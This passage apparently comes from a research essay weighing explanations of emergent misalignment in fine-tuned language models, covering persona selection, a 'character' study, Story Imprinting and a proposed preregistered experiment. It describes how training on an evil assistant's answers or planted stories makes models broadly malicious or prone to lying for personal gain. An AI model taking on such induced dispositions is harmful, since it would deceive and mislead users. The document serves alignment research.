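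The equation also provides a baseline for testing persona explanations. Suppose two datasets make a model give unsafe medical advice equally often, but one seems to be written by a malicious doctor and the other by a careless one. If the implied author matters, the two resulting models should behave differently on other subjects, and knowing the author should improve the forecast. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test this, because they took their unsafe advice from one earlier collection and did not vary the implied author.

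### The case for character

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* argues that emergent misalignment comes from a change of character rather than from the spread of errors. The paper uses "character" to mean a lasting internal disposition and "persona" to mean the way that disposition shows in behaviour.

The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One dataset contained incorrect advice. GPT-5 wrote the answers in another after being told to act as an evil assistant that intends to cause suffering. Training on the incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on the evil assistant's answers produced far more misalignment and left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

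The stable MMLU scores make it unlikely that the evil models became misaligned through a general loss of ability. But the evil assistant is also a planted character, whose traits the researchers chose and GPT-5 wrote. The experiment shows that openly malicious answers can make a model broadly malicious, but not that incorrect advice has broad effects by making the model malicious. Incorrect advice had almost no broad effect here, so there was little ordinary emergent misalignment to explain.

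A general harmfulness direction could also explain the results, since the evil answers were more openly harmful than the incorrect ones. The internal measurements don't settle the question because they are correlational, by the study's own account. Character also need not be the only hidden variable behind misalignment, according to the study.

### What Story Imprinting implies

The Truthful AI researchers say in *Story Imprinting* that their results may conflict with persona selection, and they offer pattern matching as an alternative explanation. Two of their smaller observations support this alternative. In rare cases, a fine-tuned model responded to the trigger with descriptive prose, as if it were writing a story. A new habit in the Assistant would not by itself explain this. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI systems also did not influence the Assistant significantly more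 than stories about humans did. If stories worked by providing evidence about the Assistant, those about AI systems should have influenced it more.

Defenders of persona selection can reply that evidence about the Assistant can also come from text outside its own conversations. Marks and colleagues recommend training on stories about admirable AI systems, because they expect language models to learn from role models as children do. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that the Assistant's internal representation is close to those of helpful human professionals. Stories about helpful advisers could then teach the model what someone like the Assistant does.

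In the formula for persona selection, the stories would mainly change P(*y* | *x*, *h*), the probability that a given kind of speaker responds in a certain way. A helpful adviser was very unlikely to bring up bees before training and much more likely to afterwards. P(*h*), the probability of each kind of speaker, could stay much the same. No pretrained persona would need to have the habit already, because *the persona selection model* says post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it.

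This reply makes the results compatible with persona selection, but it also makes the theory less specific. The usual account of emergent misalignment is that training selects a persona the model already has. If text about similar speakers can also change what that persona does, the theory allows many more outcomes, and any one of them is weaker evidence for it. Pattern matching has a similar weakness, because the Truthful AI researchers don't say how to calculate the similarity between two internal states.

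The two accounts may also overlap. The model's state after an insult probably includes information about who is speaking and how they have behaved. If the habit carries over because the speakers are alike, pattern matching may be how the model selects a persona.

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to vary the speaker and the situation independently. The bees-and-crows experiment varied the speaker's manner while keeping the trigger the same, and the manner made a large difference. There is less evidence about the situation. The Assistant also showed the habits when the trigger came in the user's first message, though it never came that early in the stories. So the habits don't depend on the situation matching the stories exactly, but both accounts are consistent with that.

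*Story Imprinting* is therefore evidence against a narrow version of persona selection, in which the model only chooses among existing personas, but it is consistent with a version in which the model can also learn new habits for those personas.

### A prediction fixed in advance

Researchers can study ordinary fine-tuning without planted characters, but a planted habit is still a useful marker. If fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset brings out a habit that the model learned only from stories about one kind of person, it has probably activated something specific to that kind of person.

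An experimenter could first train a chat-tuned model on stories about two kinds of financial adviser, mixed with plenty of ordinary text. Self-serving advisers recommend products that earn them a commission, and they often quote proverbs. Careless advisers make equally harmful mistakes that benefit nobody, and they often mention the weather. A second copy of the model would learn from stories with the two habits swapped.

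The experimenter would then fine-tune each copy on ordinary questions and answers about car repair. One dataset would contain bad advice that always earns the mechanic money, and another would contain equally harmful advice that earns the mechanic nothing. Neither would contain proverbs, weather, stories or financial advice. The answers in a third dataset would express harmless but unusual tastes, as in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

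Finally, the experimenter would ask about subjects other than cars and money, and count instances of the planted habits and of lying for personal gain. The stories contain no such lying, so any link between it and self-serving advice has to come from pretraining.

| Explanation | Planted habit | Lying for personal gain | Harmless but unusual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Matches the kind of mechanic in the data | More common after self-serving advice than after careless advice | Little effect |
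| General harmfulness direction | No consistent match | About equally common after both | Little effect |
| Weakened safety training | No consistent match | About equally common after both | Also increases lying |
| Pattern matching | Matches mainly when the test resembles the stories | Differs mainly when the test resembles the training data | Little effect |

If both the planted habit and the lying matched the kind of mechanic, the same ordinary dataset would have brought out both a planted trait and a pretrained one. That result would connect planted characters to ordinary fine-tuning much more directly than another successful experiment with planted characters alone. If only the planted habit matched, the two kinds of trait would have responded differently to the same data, which would count against premise 3.

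A narrower direction for selfishness could also pass this test if the stories had linked the proverbs to it. But a direction that links selfish advice, lying and proverbs would already do much of what persona selection predicts a character would do.

Before training, the experimenter would publish the judges, the cut-offs, the number of random seeds and the smallest difference that counts as a success. For example, success might require that lying be at least 10 percentage points more common after the self-serving advice, according to every judge, and that the odds of the matching habit at least double. Supporters of persona selection and of its rivals would also state how likely they thought success was. If they gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, as in the earlier example, a success would raise the probability of persona selection from 0.50 to 0.89, and a failure would lower it to 0.18.
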